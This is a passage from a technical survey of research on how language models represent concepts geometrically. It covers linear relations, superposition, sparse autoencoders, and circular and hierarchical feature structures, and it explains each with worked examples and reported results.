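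Merullo and colleagues called a relation linear if one matrix W and one constant vector b could approximate most of the network's computation. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model has a vector s for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and Ws + b should approximate the final vector that leads to "trumpet". This requirement is looser than a constant offset because W can move different subjects by different amounts. They estimated W and b from eight examples per relation, then used them to edit s so that the model would give another musician's instrument, such as "guitar". The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

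For 24 factual relations, the number of times subject and object appeared in the same training sequence had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for objects alone. The counts cover eight points in OLMo's training, from 41 billion to about 2 trillion tokens. Causality scores averaged above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. It made no difference whether a relation passed the threshold early or late in training.

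Models can also state facts correctly without representing them linearly. OLMo 7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average in the training data.

This evidence is correlational, because Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model with more or fewer mentions of a relation. Neither theory predicts a threshold. The ratio argument depends on relative frequencies, so a rare relation could satisfy it as well as a common one. A threshold could plausibly arise because a model needs many examples to estimate the ratios, but nobody has derived the figure of 1,000 or 4,000 from such an argument.

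### Circles and curves from the same counts

Unlike gender, which has two values in these models, the time of year varies continuously. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. The paper calls this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount barely changes how often they co-occur relative to chance.

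For example, suppose that, on a scale like PMI, each of the four seasons scores 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbors and −1 with the opposite season. The dot products of the word vectors must equal these scores. They do if winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), and these four points lie on a circle.

For a month at angle θ around the calendar, Karkada and colleagues prove that the embedding has the form

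u = (a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

The amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls as the interval grows, and in real text they decrease along the series. The first two coordinates therefore dominate and form a circle. Years don't wrap around, so their vectors form an open curve with ripples from the faster waves. A linear probe can still recover the year, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line.

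The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of large language models. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. Korchinski and colleagues explained the same robustness for analogies. The two theories complement each other because yes-or-no attributes give equal offsets, while continuous ones give curves.

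*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the approach to categories. Words that are closer in a taxonomy co-occur more often. Nava and Wyart derive from this that the direction of greatest variation between branches separates broad categories, such as plants and animals, while directions of smaller variation separate narrower ones, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in word2vec and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. Park and others had earlier explained the geometry by its function. Changing "bird" to "fish" should leave the probability of "animal" unchanged, so the direction from "bird" to "fish" should be at right angles to the direction for "animal". Nava and Wyart's result shows that approximately the same geometry can arise without any mechanism specific to hierarchies, though it doesn't refute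 the functional account.

### How alignment changes during training

Jiang and colleagues prove where gradient descent ends up, but real networks often do not reach perfect alignment. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) solves the whole course of training exactly for a small case. The data vary in shape (square or circle) and color (red or blue). The alignment α is the cosine similarity between two difference vectors, red square minus red circle and blue square minus blue circle.

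Their network has two layers and no nonlinearity. It minimizes squared error, and its output layer is always at its optimum for the current hidden layer. They also assume a symmetry in the data that lets them separate variation due to shape from variation due to the combination of shape and color, such as a signal that red squares share with blue circles. Let ν be the strength of the combination signal divided by that of the shape signal. After unlimited training, the alignment is

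α = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

where ν_in describes the inputs and ν_out the target outputs. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6. If either is zero, α is 1.

The simplified loss of Jiang and colleagues has no combination signal in its targets, so both theories predict perfect alignment in that case. Their predictions differ when the targets do contain a combination signal, for which Yang and colleagues predict a lower final alignment. Alignment can also overshoot that final value. If the shape signal dominates and the initial weights are very small, α climbs almost to 1 and stays there for a long time before it falls, so the network looks perfectly linear if training stops during that period.

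Yang and colleagues extend the endpoint formula to deeper linear networks, where adding layers improves the final alignment if the targets are better aligned than the inputs. For nonlinear networks, they cover only the case of two layers and infinite width, and they prove that two common kinds of nonlinearity, including ReLU, never strengthen a positive alignment and generally weaken it.

To test this in a transformer, they replaced the nonlinearity in the last MLP layer of Gemma 4 E2B with a function that leaves its input unchanged. Alignment rose for all 18 language pairs they tried. Probes generalized at least as well for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. The theory doesn't cover attention or the training of transformers.

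### Between the first layer and the last

The co-occurrence proofs apply to word embeddings, which correspond most closely to a transformer's first layer. The theorems of Jiang and colleagues and of Park and colleagues hold only for the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out. Merullo and colleagues measure a middle layer but offer no theory of it.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a theory that covers every layer. It proves that, early in training, the weights of a transformer without MLPs can be approximated by formulas built from three statistics: which token directly follows which, which tokens follow similar predecessors, and which tokens tend to appear earlier in the same text. The formulas are the same for every layer, and the layers diverge only later in training. But the proof assumes a residual stream with one dimension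 for every token in the vocabulary, so it doesn't explain how a model fits its concepts into fewer dimensions.

In trained models, corpus averages still account for much of how a token's average vector changes from layer to layer. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predicted these changes for the 1,000 most common tokens by replacing each head's attention with its average over a corpus and keeping the model's own weights. After centering, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors, averaged over layers, was 0.907 in GPT-2 and 0.816 in Qwen-3-14B. With plain co-occurrence counts in place of average attention, the figures were 0.834 and 0.258, though numerical instability contributed to the low figure for Qwen.

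These are averages over many contexts, so they leave out what a model computes for a particular one. Adler and colleagues measured how much this matters in Pythia, a family of models with public training checkpoints. For roughly the first hundred training steps, replacing attention with its average, adjusted only for which tokens were present, barely changed the loss. After that, the increase in loss from this replacement grew sharply, around the time the models learned to continue sequences that had appeared earlier in the text.

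Context also affects how models represent abstract concepts. Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trace a linear direction for truth to the co-occurrence of whole statements, since true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones. But *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that such directions can flip when a model's answers change during a conversation, even a fictional one that researchers supply as though the model had produced it. The model's weights and training data don't change during the conversation, so a fixed average over the corpus cannot explain the flip.

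## How a space stores more features than it has dimensions

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to each other. The residual stream of a language model has a few thousand dimensions, but a model that can discuss chemistry, football and French grammar presumably uses many more features than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the features' directions overlap a little. The overlap causes some interference, which is tolerable because only a few features are active in any one piece of text.

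### Nearly right angles

Allowing angles slightly off 90 degrees makes room for far more directions. Suppose we build vectors in d dimensions by tossing a coin for each entry, which becomes either 1/√d or −1/√d. Every vector then has length 1. The dot product of two such vectors, like that of other random unit vectors, is typically about 1/√d in size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random terms, limits how often it exceeds some value μ:

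P(|aᵢ · aⱼ| ≥ μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

Since m vectors form about m²/2 pairs, we can find m vectors whose pairwise cosine similarities all have magnitude below μ as long as m² exp(−dμ²/2) is less than 1. For μ = 0.1, this allows about 28,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192, because doubling the dimensions squares the number of vectors.

Readings become less accurate as more features are active at once, because each active feature adds its own error to the reading of every other feature. If 20 features are active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, errors of up to 0.1 each could add up to 2, twice the true value of 1. Usually the errors have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about √20/√4,096, or 0.07. With 2,000 active features, the typical error would be 0.7, and the reading would be nearly useless.

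### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has three unit-length write directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. The dot product of any two is −0.5. Each feature's read direction is the same as its write direction. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

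If the first two features are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU still sets the third to zero, but the readings for the two active features are half what they should be. If all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no method of reading can distinguish this case from one in which nothing is active.

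Choosing separate read directions solved the problem for cat and happy, but it can't solve this one. A read direction for the first feature would have to be at right angles to the directions of the other two, and the only vector in the plane that meets this condition is the zero vector.

Shi and colleagues also work out when sharing is worthwhile, using two features on a single line. One has the write direction 1 and the other −1, so the activation is the first value minus the second. A ReLU of the activation reads the first feature, and a ReLU of its negative reads the second. If each feature is independently on with probability p, the readings are wrong only when both are on, and the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. For features that are on 1% of the time, the error is 0.0002 with sharing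 and 0.01 with one feature dropped.

Without the ReLU, the best linear reading explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that a network stores well.

### The toy model of 2022

These arrangements are easy to design by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds them too. Their network compresses a list x of m feature values into d numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list:

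h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is both the write and read direction of feature i. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers designate as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were always active, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

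The loss explains why. If a single feature is active with value 1, the total over all such cases is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The sum on the left rewards the network for storing a feature, and the sum on the right penalizes interference. With zero biases, a negative dot product between two features costs nothing because the ReLU removes it. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, though it makes active features read too low. Without the ReLU, every overlap has a cost, and storing more than d features never pays.

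The best arrangement can change abruptly. For two features and one dimension, a small change in sparsity or importance can switch the best solution from dropping a feature to storing both in opposite directions. To study larger cases, Elhage and colleagues measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. In the 120-degree triangle, each feature scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. In a trained network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions, corresponding to pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

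Correlations between features also affected their directions. The network tended to place features that occurred together at right angles and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. If two correlated features could not both fit, the network used a single direction to store their sum.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the pentagons and other shapes formed by features were partly peculiar to their model, and later work supports this. Shi and colleagues describe a similar model with a quadratic objective that arranges features in one large overlapping block instead of the small shapes found in the ReLU model. The trade-off between storing a feature and avoiding interference seems more likely than the shapes to carry over to real networks.

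### From partial to full representation

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same model at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and one with vectors of almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The network stored only the first group, which always contained more features than the network had dimensions. As the width increased, the share of features stored rose smoothly until, at a critical width, the network stored all of them.

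Leaving a feature out costs the same at any width. Storing it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the network gets wider. If k features are active on average, the two costs balance at a width of roughly

d ≈ k log(m/k)

For 10,000 features with 50 active, the critical width is about 265 dimensions, times a constant that depends on how much the feature values vary. Far below this width, the loss is roughly proportional to k, the number of active features, and adding dimensions reduces it only slowly. Far above it, the loss is roughly proportional to k²/d, where d is the number of dimensions, so doubling the width halves the loss.

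When some features are more common than others, the network stores the common ones first and gives them more of the space. This raises the critical width, because the rarest features are stored last, but it lowers the overall loss. Guo and colleagues tested only moderately uneven frequencies and a simplified kind of correlation, so the formula may not hold for the features of real text.

### What a linear reader can recover

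Toy networks show how training arranges features, but not the best possible arrangement. Garg and colleagues considered m features with values between −1 and 1. They asked how many dimensions a layer needs for every feature to be recoverable with an error below ε, whichever k of them are active.

The number of dimensions needed to store m features, of which at most k are active at once, depends on how the features are read out. Work in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, showed in 2006 that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions suffice if the readout can be nonlinear. One such procedure takes all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This favors lists with few nonzero entries, and for suitable write directions it recovers the true list exactly.

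A linear reader uses one fixed direction to read each feature. Garg and colleagues prove that when k of m features are active, this reader needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that on the order of k² log m are enough. Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the number of dimensions needed, compared with roughly doubling it for a nonlinear reader. With either reader, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if k is fixed.

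The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough gives each feature one of the coin-toss vectors as both its read and write direction. If every dot product between different vectors is below ε/k, then k active features together cause an error below ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping all the dot products below μ takes on the order of (log m)/μ² dimensions. Setting μ = ε/k gives k² log m / ε², where k is squared because each dot product has to be k times smaller.

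The lower bound is harder to prove. Crowded write directions must overlap, but separate read directions can make those overlaps harmless, so proving that they overlap isn't enough. Garg and colleagues consider the table of dot products between every read direction and every write direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank, the number of independent columns, is at most d.

A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, some pair of features must therefore interfere by more than ε/k. One such pair is not enough to push the error above ε, so the proof applies the theorem to every group of about m/4k features and finds an interfering pair in each. These pairs form a graph in which each feature is a point and each interfering pair is connected. Turán's theorem implies that a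 graph with a connection inside every group of that size has many connections, so some feature must receive interference from at least 2k others. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and activating those k together causes an error above ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the reader does not avoid the k² bound. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for features that are either on or off. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if it can separate "on" from "off", a threshold on the linear reading can too. In the 120-degree example, the ReLU corrected the readings of the inactive features, but a threshold of 0.25 would have shown which features were on without it when one or two were active.

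Each MLP neuron in the next layer reads its input linearly, then applies a bias and a nonlinearity. If the features are packed too densely for a linear readout, a single neuron can't reliably pick one out, and the network needs several steps of computation to recover it. A layer with N neurons also has only N read directions, so it can't read out exponentially many features one at a time. Computing new features can take far more width than storing them. Overlap between features also creates unwanted connections in the weights, called "interference weights", which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

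The number of dimensions has to grow as k² only if the readout must work for every possible combination of k active features. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for any given combination, randomly chosen directions work with high probability in on the order of k log m dimensions, where m is the number of features. The errors partly cancel, so they grow as √k rather than k. With a million features, 10 of them active, and an allowed error of 0.5, Vompa's formula without noise gives about 1,500 dimensions for a 99% chance of success, while Garg and colleagues' construction for all combinations gives about 26,000.

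The worst combination rarely occurs in a language model, so the smaller figure is probably closer to what the model needs. But a trained model's directions are not random. Vompa suggests that "Christmas" and "December" might have similar directions because they often occur together. This overlap helps when both are present but could cause errors in a text about Christmas in July.

### Recovering the directions with sparse autoencoders

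All these results assume that somebody knows the write directions. In a real model nobody does, and researchers have to estimate them from activations. A sparse autoencoder does this with two matrices:

z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The entries of z are called latents, and they usually far outnumber the dimensions of the activation h. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most latents at zero. If training succeeds, each row of U is a read direction and each column of D is a write direction.

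Shi and colleagues review several ways the method loses information. The original way of enforcing sparsity penalizes the size of the latents, so training makes them too small. Later designs avoid this by deciding whether a latent is active separately from how large it is, or by keeping only a fixed number of the largest latents. Many latents also stop activating altogether, up to 90% of them in very wide autoencoders. Better training methods reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

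Absorption is a subtler problem. A latent for "starts with S" might not activate on the word "short" because a latent for "short" already includes that information, and training favors using one latent over two. Anyone who relied on the general latent would then miss some words. One design trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, so that general latents have to cover these cases without the specialized ones. In Gemma 2 2B, this reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but made reconstruction slightly worse.

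Autoencoders also concentrate on whatever varies most, even if the model hardly uses it. In one case, an autoencoder had 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction. Replacing the activation along that direction, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained partly to preserve the model's output used two latents for that direction.

Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, so even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a dictionary's directions are the right ones. The number of latents is also not a count of the model's features, because researchers choose it in advance. A 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active, and many latents in such dictionaries probably overlap.

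Vompa adds that a standard sparse autoencoder reads features linearly, so it has the same limits as a single layer of neurons. A transformer has many layers and could in principle recover features in several steps, including some that the autoencoder would miss. Vompa's alternative repeatedly subtracts its current reconstruction from the activation and uses the remainder to correct its estimates. It is unknown whether language models store features that densely.

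### Evidence from large models

Large language models very probably use superposition, but most of the evidence is indirect. Polysemantic neurons, which prompted the idea, are weak evidence because they can occur without superposition. Suppose two features have one neuron each, and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the features are still at right angles. Shi and colleagues also describe small networks in which features shared neurons even though there were enough for every feature, because several features happened to be linked most strongly to the same neuron at the start of training.

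Token embeddings are a clearer case, though an easy one. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured the cosine similarities between embeddings in dozens of open models. A typical vocabulary has 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, but the embeddings have only 768 to 8,192 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. In one group of models, mostly those with more dimensions, the similarities clustered tightly around zero. In the other group, the average similarity was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in the second group use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

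Embeddings start out random, and random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the tight clusters mainly show that training preserved this arrangement. Each position starts with one token, so k is 1, which avoids the hard part of the problem. Guha assumes that features in later layers can overlap as much as tokens do, but did not measure this.

The way loss changes with model size provides more evidence. In 2025, Liu and others used the toy model to predict that loss should be proportional to 1/d when a network stores all its features with overlap. In open language models, they found that loss fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. But Shi and colleagues note that the analysis treats tokens as the features and covers only the unembedding matrix, so it doesn't establish why the loss falls.

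A 2023 study of the Pythia models found neurons that each responded to a particular two-word phrase and to many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three neurons that responded to the same phrase identified it almost perfectly. Superposition predicts this pattern, but the study was not designed to show that the features outnumbered the neurons.

A direct test would be to identify more features at one layer than the layer has dimensions, then recover them all with a single readout. Sparse autoencoders come closest to this. They have produced millions of latents from a few thousand dimensions, and many of those latents are easy to interpret. However, autoencoders whose directions stay close to their random starting values do nearly as well on several of the usual tests, so a high score is not enough to show that the latents are the model's own features.

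## Concepts encoded as circles, curves and subspaces

The days of the week repeat, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Seven points on a circle can represent this, but they need two dimensions, because a line has two ends and would separate the first day from the last. Language models contain such circles and several other shapes, and researchers disagree about how much these shapes count against the linear representation hypothesis.

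### Features that no rotation can split

A concept that occupies two dimensions may just be two separate concepts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) therefore ask whether rotating and shifting the coordinates can split a feature into simpler parts. The feature is reducible if the parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or if they never occur together, as with dog breeds that each have their own direction. If no rotation and shift produces such parts, the feature is irreducible.

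A circle passes this test. A point at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ, and each limits the other. For example, if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Rotating a circle gives the same circle, so no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent. Both coordinates are also nonzero at most points, so they occur together.

Real activations fit these definitions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the information the two coordinates share after they are rotated to make it as small as possible. The second is the largest fraction of points that have nearly the same value along any one direction. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

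To find candidates, they grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar write directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century, in the groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. The radius varied with how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone. They found few other interpretable shapes, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

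### Editing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, even though it has the circles. A circle can therefore exist without supporting this arithmetic, which would be expected if word co-occurrence is enough to produce the circle, as Karkada and colleagues argue.

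In Mistral and Llama, the circle affects the answer. The researchers trained a linear probe to map the activation at "Monday" to a point on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved that point to Thursday's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt, so the circle alone was nearly enough to determine which day the model used.

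They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral and found that the angle encoded the day. Values between days had sensible positions too, as Mistral's activation for Monday shifted toward Tuesday in "very late on Monday" and toward Sunday in "very early on Monday".

### The night sky and the tree of categories

Positions in the night sky can be represented as points on a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They predicted each object's position from the activations, using a linear regression fitted to all the other objects. In six of the models, the median error at the best layers was between 12 and 21 degrees, not much more than the radius of a typical constellation.

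A flat star chart would also place most neighbors together, but it has to cut the sky somewhere, separating neighbors on either side. The strongest components of the activations showed no sign of such a cut. However, Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not edit the sphere to see whether the models use it. The signal also nearly vanished from those components on prompts about other topics, such as who discovered an object. The models can state coordinates far more accurately than the sphere would allow, and the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, barely showed the sphere but could place over 70% of the objects to within one degree. The models probably also hold the coordinates in another form.

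In 2025, Park and others extended their theory of word pairs to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal". According to the summary in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), the theory represents such a concept as a vector with a definite length, and a category with several members as the polytope whose corners are the members' vectors. This is usually a simplex, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, adds that a hierarchy corresponds to right angles. In the earlier example of birds, fish and animals, "bird" could be (1, 0, 2), "fish" (0, 1, 2) and the direction for "animal" (0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to the difference between "bird" and "fish", (1, −1, 0). The corner for "bird" can in turn stand for a smaller polytope of species, which differ from one another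 along further dimensions.

That work covered only unembedding vectors, and the same geometry appeared for categories of random objects, so it is weak evidence about what models compute. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied intermediate layers instead. For each step up a hierarchy, such as from a country (the child) to its region (the parent), they estimated a linear map from the child's activation to the parent's at a later layer. They then used an approximate inverse of the map to find a direction for each parent. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

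Across five domains, these directions identified the right parent 75% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's made the new parent more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions. For example, such an edit could make Germany more probable than France after "Paris is part of". Edits worked much less often in some models. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parents of organisms 80% of the time, but only 12% of the edits worked. Each domain had its own subspace, but the arrangement inside these subspaces was similar across domains.

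### Who did what to whom

"The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words. If an activation were just the sum of one vector per word, the two sentences would have the same activation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models bind each word, or filler, to its role in the sentence. They use tensor products, an older method of encoding structure in vectors. Binding a filler f to a role r produces a grid that contains the product of every entry of f with every entry of r, and the grids for all the pairs are then added:

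f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

Let actor be (1, 2), chef (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). With the actor as subject, the sum has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). With the chef as subject, the rows are (4, 1) and (3, 2), so the two sentences now have different encodings.

We can recover the subject by multiplying the grid by an unbinding vector, whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here that vector is (1, −1), which turns the first grid into (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), the actor. The role vectors work like write directions, and the unbinding vectors work like read directions. The role vectors don't have to be at right angles, but none can be a weighted sum of the others.

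A model's activation has fewer entries than such a grid usually would, so Zhang and McCoy assume that the activation is a linear function of the grid's entries. They tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The fitted function explained more than 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models at the period ending the sentence, and more than 90% in three models that produce sentence embeddings.

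The fit shows that the contributions of subject, verb and object are roughly additive. It is weaker evidence that "chef" has the same filler vector in both roles, because a separate vector for every combination of word and role would fit at least as well. Zhang and McCoy argue against that alternative because it would require an enormous number of vectors for natural language.

### Position encoded as length

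Binding fails if the roles differ only in length. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single vector. The networks had to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. Networks with 512 or more dimensions had a separate subspace for each position. In networks with 48 or 64 dimensions, each symbol had the same direction wherever it appeared, and its position determined its vector's length.

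Suppose A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), and the network stores the first symbol at length 1 and the second at length 0.1. The four possible sequences are then

BB = (0, 1.1), BA = (0.1, 1), AB = (1, 0.1), AA = (1.1, 0)

These points lie on a straight line in the order given. A single cutoff separates the sequences that start with B from those that start with A. But the second symbols alternate along the line (B, A, B, A), so no linear probe can read them. The network has to output the larger symbol first, then receive it back as input. Subtracting it leaves the smaller one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

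To test this account, researchers replaced a symbol by adding the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, scaled for the position. This worked 83% of the time with 48 dimensions and 87% with 64, whereas swapping linear subspaces never worked. The small networks may have too few dimensions for a linear code, which would need 270 directions for 30 symbols in nine positions, while an onion code needs only 30.

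This is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear hypothesis, that all features are linear. However, it comes from small networks trained on a single task, and an onion's contents can only be read in order, which would not suit a model that needs to look up any earlier word at any time. Csordás and colleagues think onions could also arise in transformers, but did not test any.

### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

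Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for the number of latents active at once, but not for the total number in its dictionary. Describing a point on a circle by two coordinates usually takes at least two active latents. If each latent covers a short stretch of the circle instead, one active latent may be enough. Training therefore favors many local latents, an arrangement known as tiling. Someone who inspects the latents individually might mistake one concept for dozens.

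*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder may represent a curve. The autoencoder may capture the curve, so that one small group of latents reconstructs every point on it. It may shatter the curve into stretches, with a latent for each. Or it may dilute the curve across many overlapping latents, so that no small group can reconstruct it.

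Tests of five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B showed mostly dilution. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well past the number of dimensions the curve occupied. Some of the latents for calendar years responded to the final digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

Steering with a single latent often works badly, possibly because it can push the activation off the curve. When Bhalla and colleagues instead moved the activation gradually from its average for Wednesday to its average for Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

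To recover a curve, researchers must work out which latents belong together. Grouping latents by similar write directions, as Engels and colleagues did, failed to separate those for days, colors and temperatures. A statistical model of which latents activate together or exclude each other separated them, although this comparison used only three latents per concept. The model also revealed a previously unknown curve for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

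### Ordered quantities

Some ordered quantities do not form a tidy curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, averaged the activations for each value of several quantities in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They counted how many principal components (the directions of greatest variation) were needed to account for 90% of the differences between the averages. At middle to late layers, one component was enough for the column of a table or the nesting depth of brackets. Code indentation took two or three. The order of magnitude of a number took four or five, and its values were not arranged in a clear order.

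The evidence is stronger for table columns than for brackets. Probes identified the column on new text at least 98% of the time. For bracket depth, they scored at least 99% on their training data but only 53–57% on new text. In the smaller Gemma model, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, but the one for depth 0 did not. The single component could therefore mostly reflect whether a token is inside any brackets.

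Bassi and Tomar also swapped the three main directions between tokens with different values. Probe accuracy fell at least 28 times as much as when they swapped random directions. This shows that the three directions contain the information the probes read, but not that the model uses it.

Even when a model has a curve, it may use only part of it. Researchers have found that models represent numbers on a helix. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and found curved number representations there too. But the comparison mainly used one direction for each number:

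x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are functions that increase with the numbers. Moving the activation within the plane of v₁ and v₂ was enough to change which number the model chose, even though the residual stream has 3,584 dimensions.

The rest of the curve could serve to identify the number. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a one-layer attention model to output the largest number so far in a sequence, with numbers from 1 to 1,000. They wrote the vector for number i as

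Eᵢ = aᵢp + rᵢ

where p is a fixed direction, aᵢ grows with the number and rᵢ is at right angles to p. With aᵢp alone, the model could pick out the largest number but not say which number it was. The output score for any number j would be aᵢ times p · Uⱼ, where Uⱼ is the read direction for that output. Since aᵢ is positive, the same j would win whatever i was.

Edits to the trained model showed these separate roles. Suppose a sequence contains 300 and later 500. If the aᵢp of the 300 is replaced with that of 700, the model should keep answering 300 even after it reaches 500. Edits of this kind succeeded at 40% of the relevant positions and changed the identity of the output at fewer than 1%. If the rᵢ of the 300 is replaced with that of 700 instead, the model should answer 700 wherever it would have answered 300, and it did so 92% of the time.

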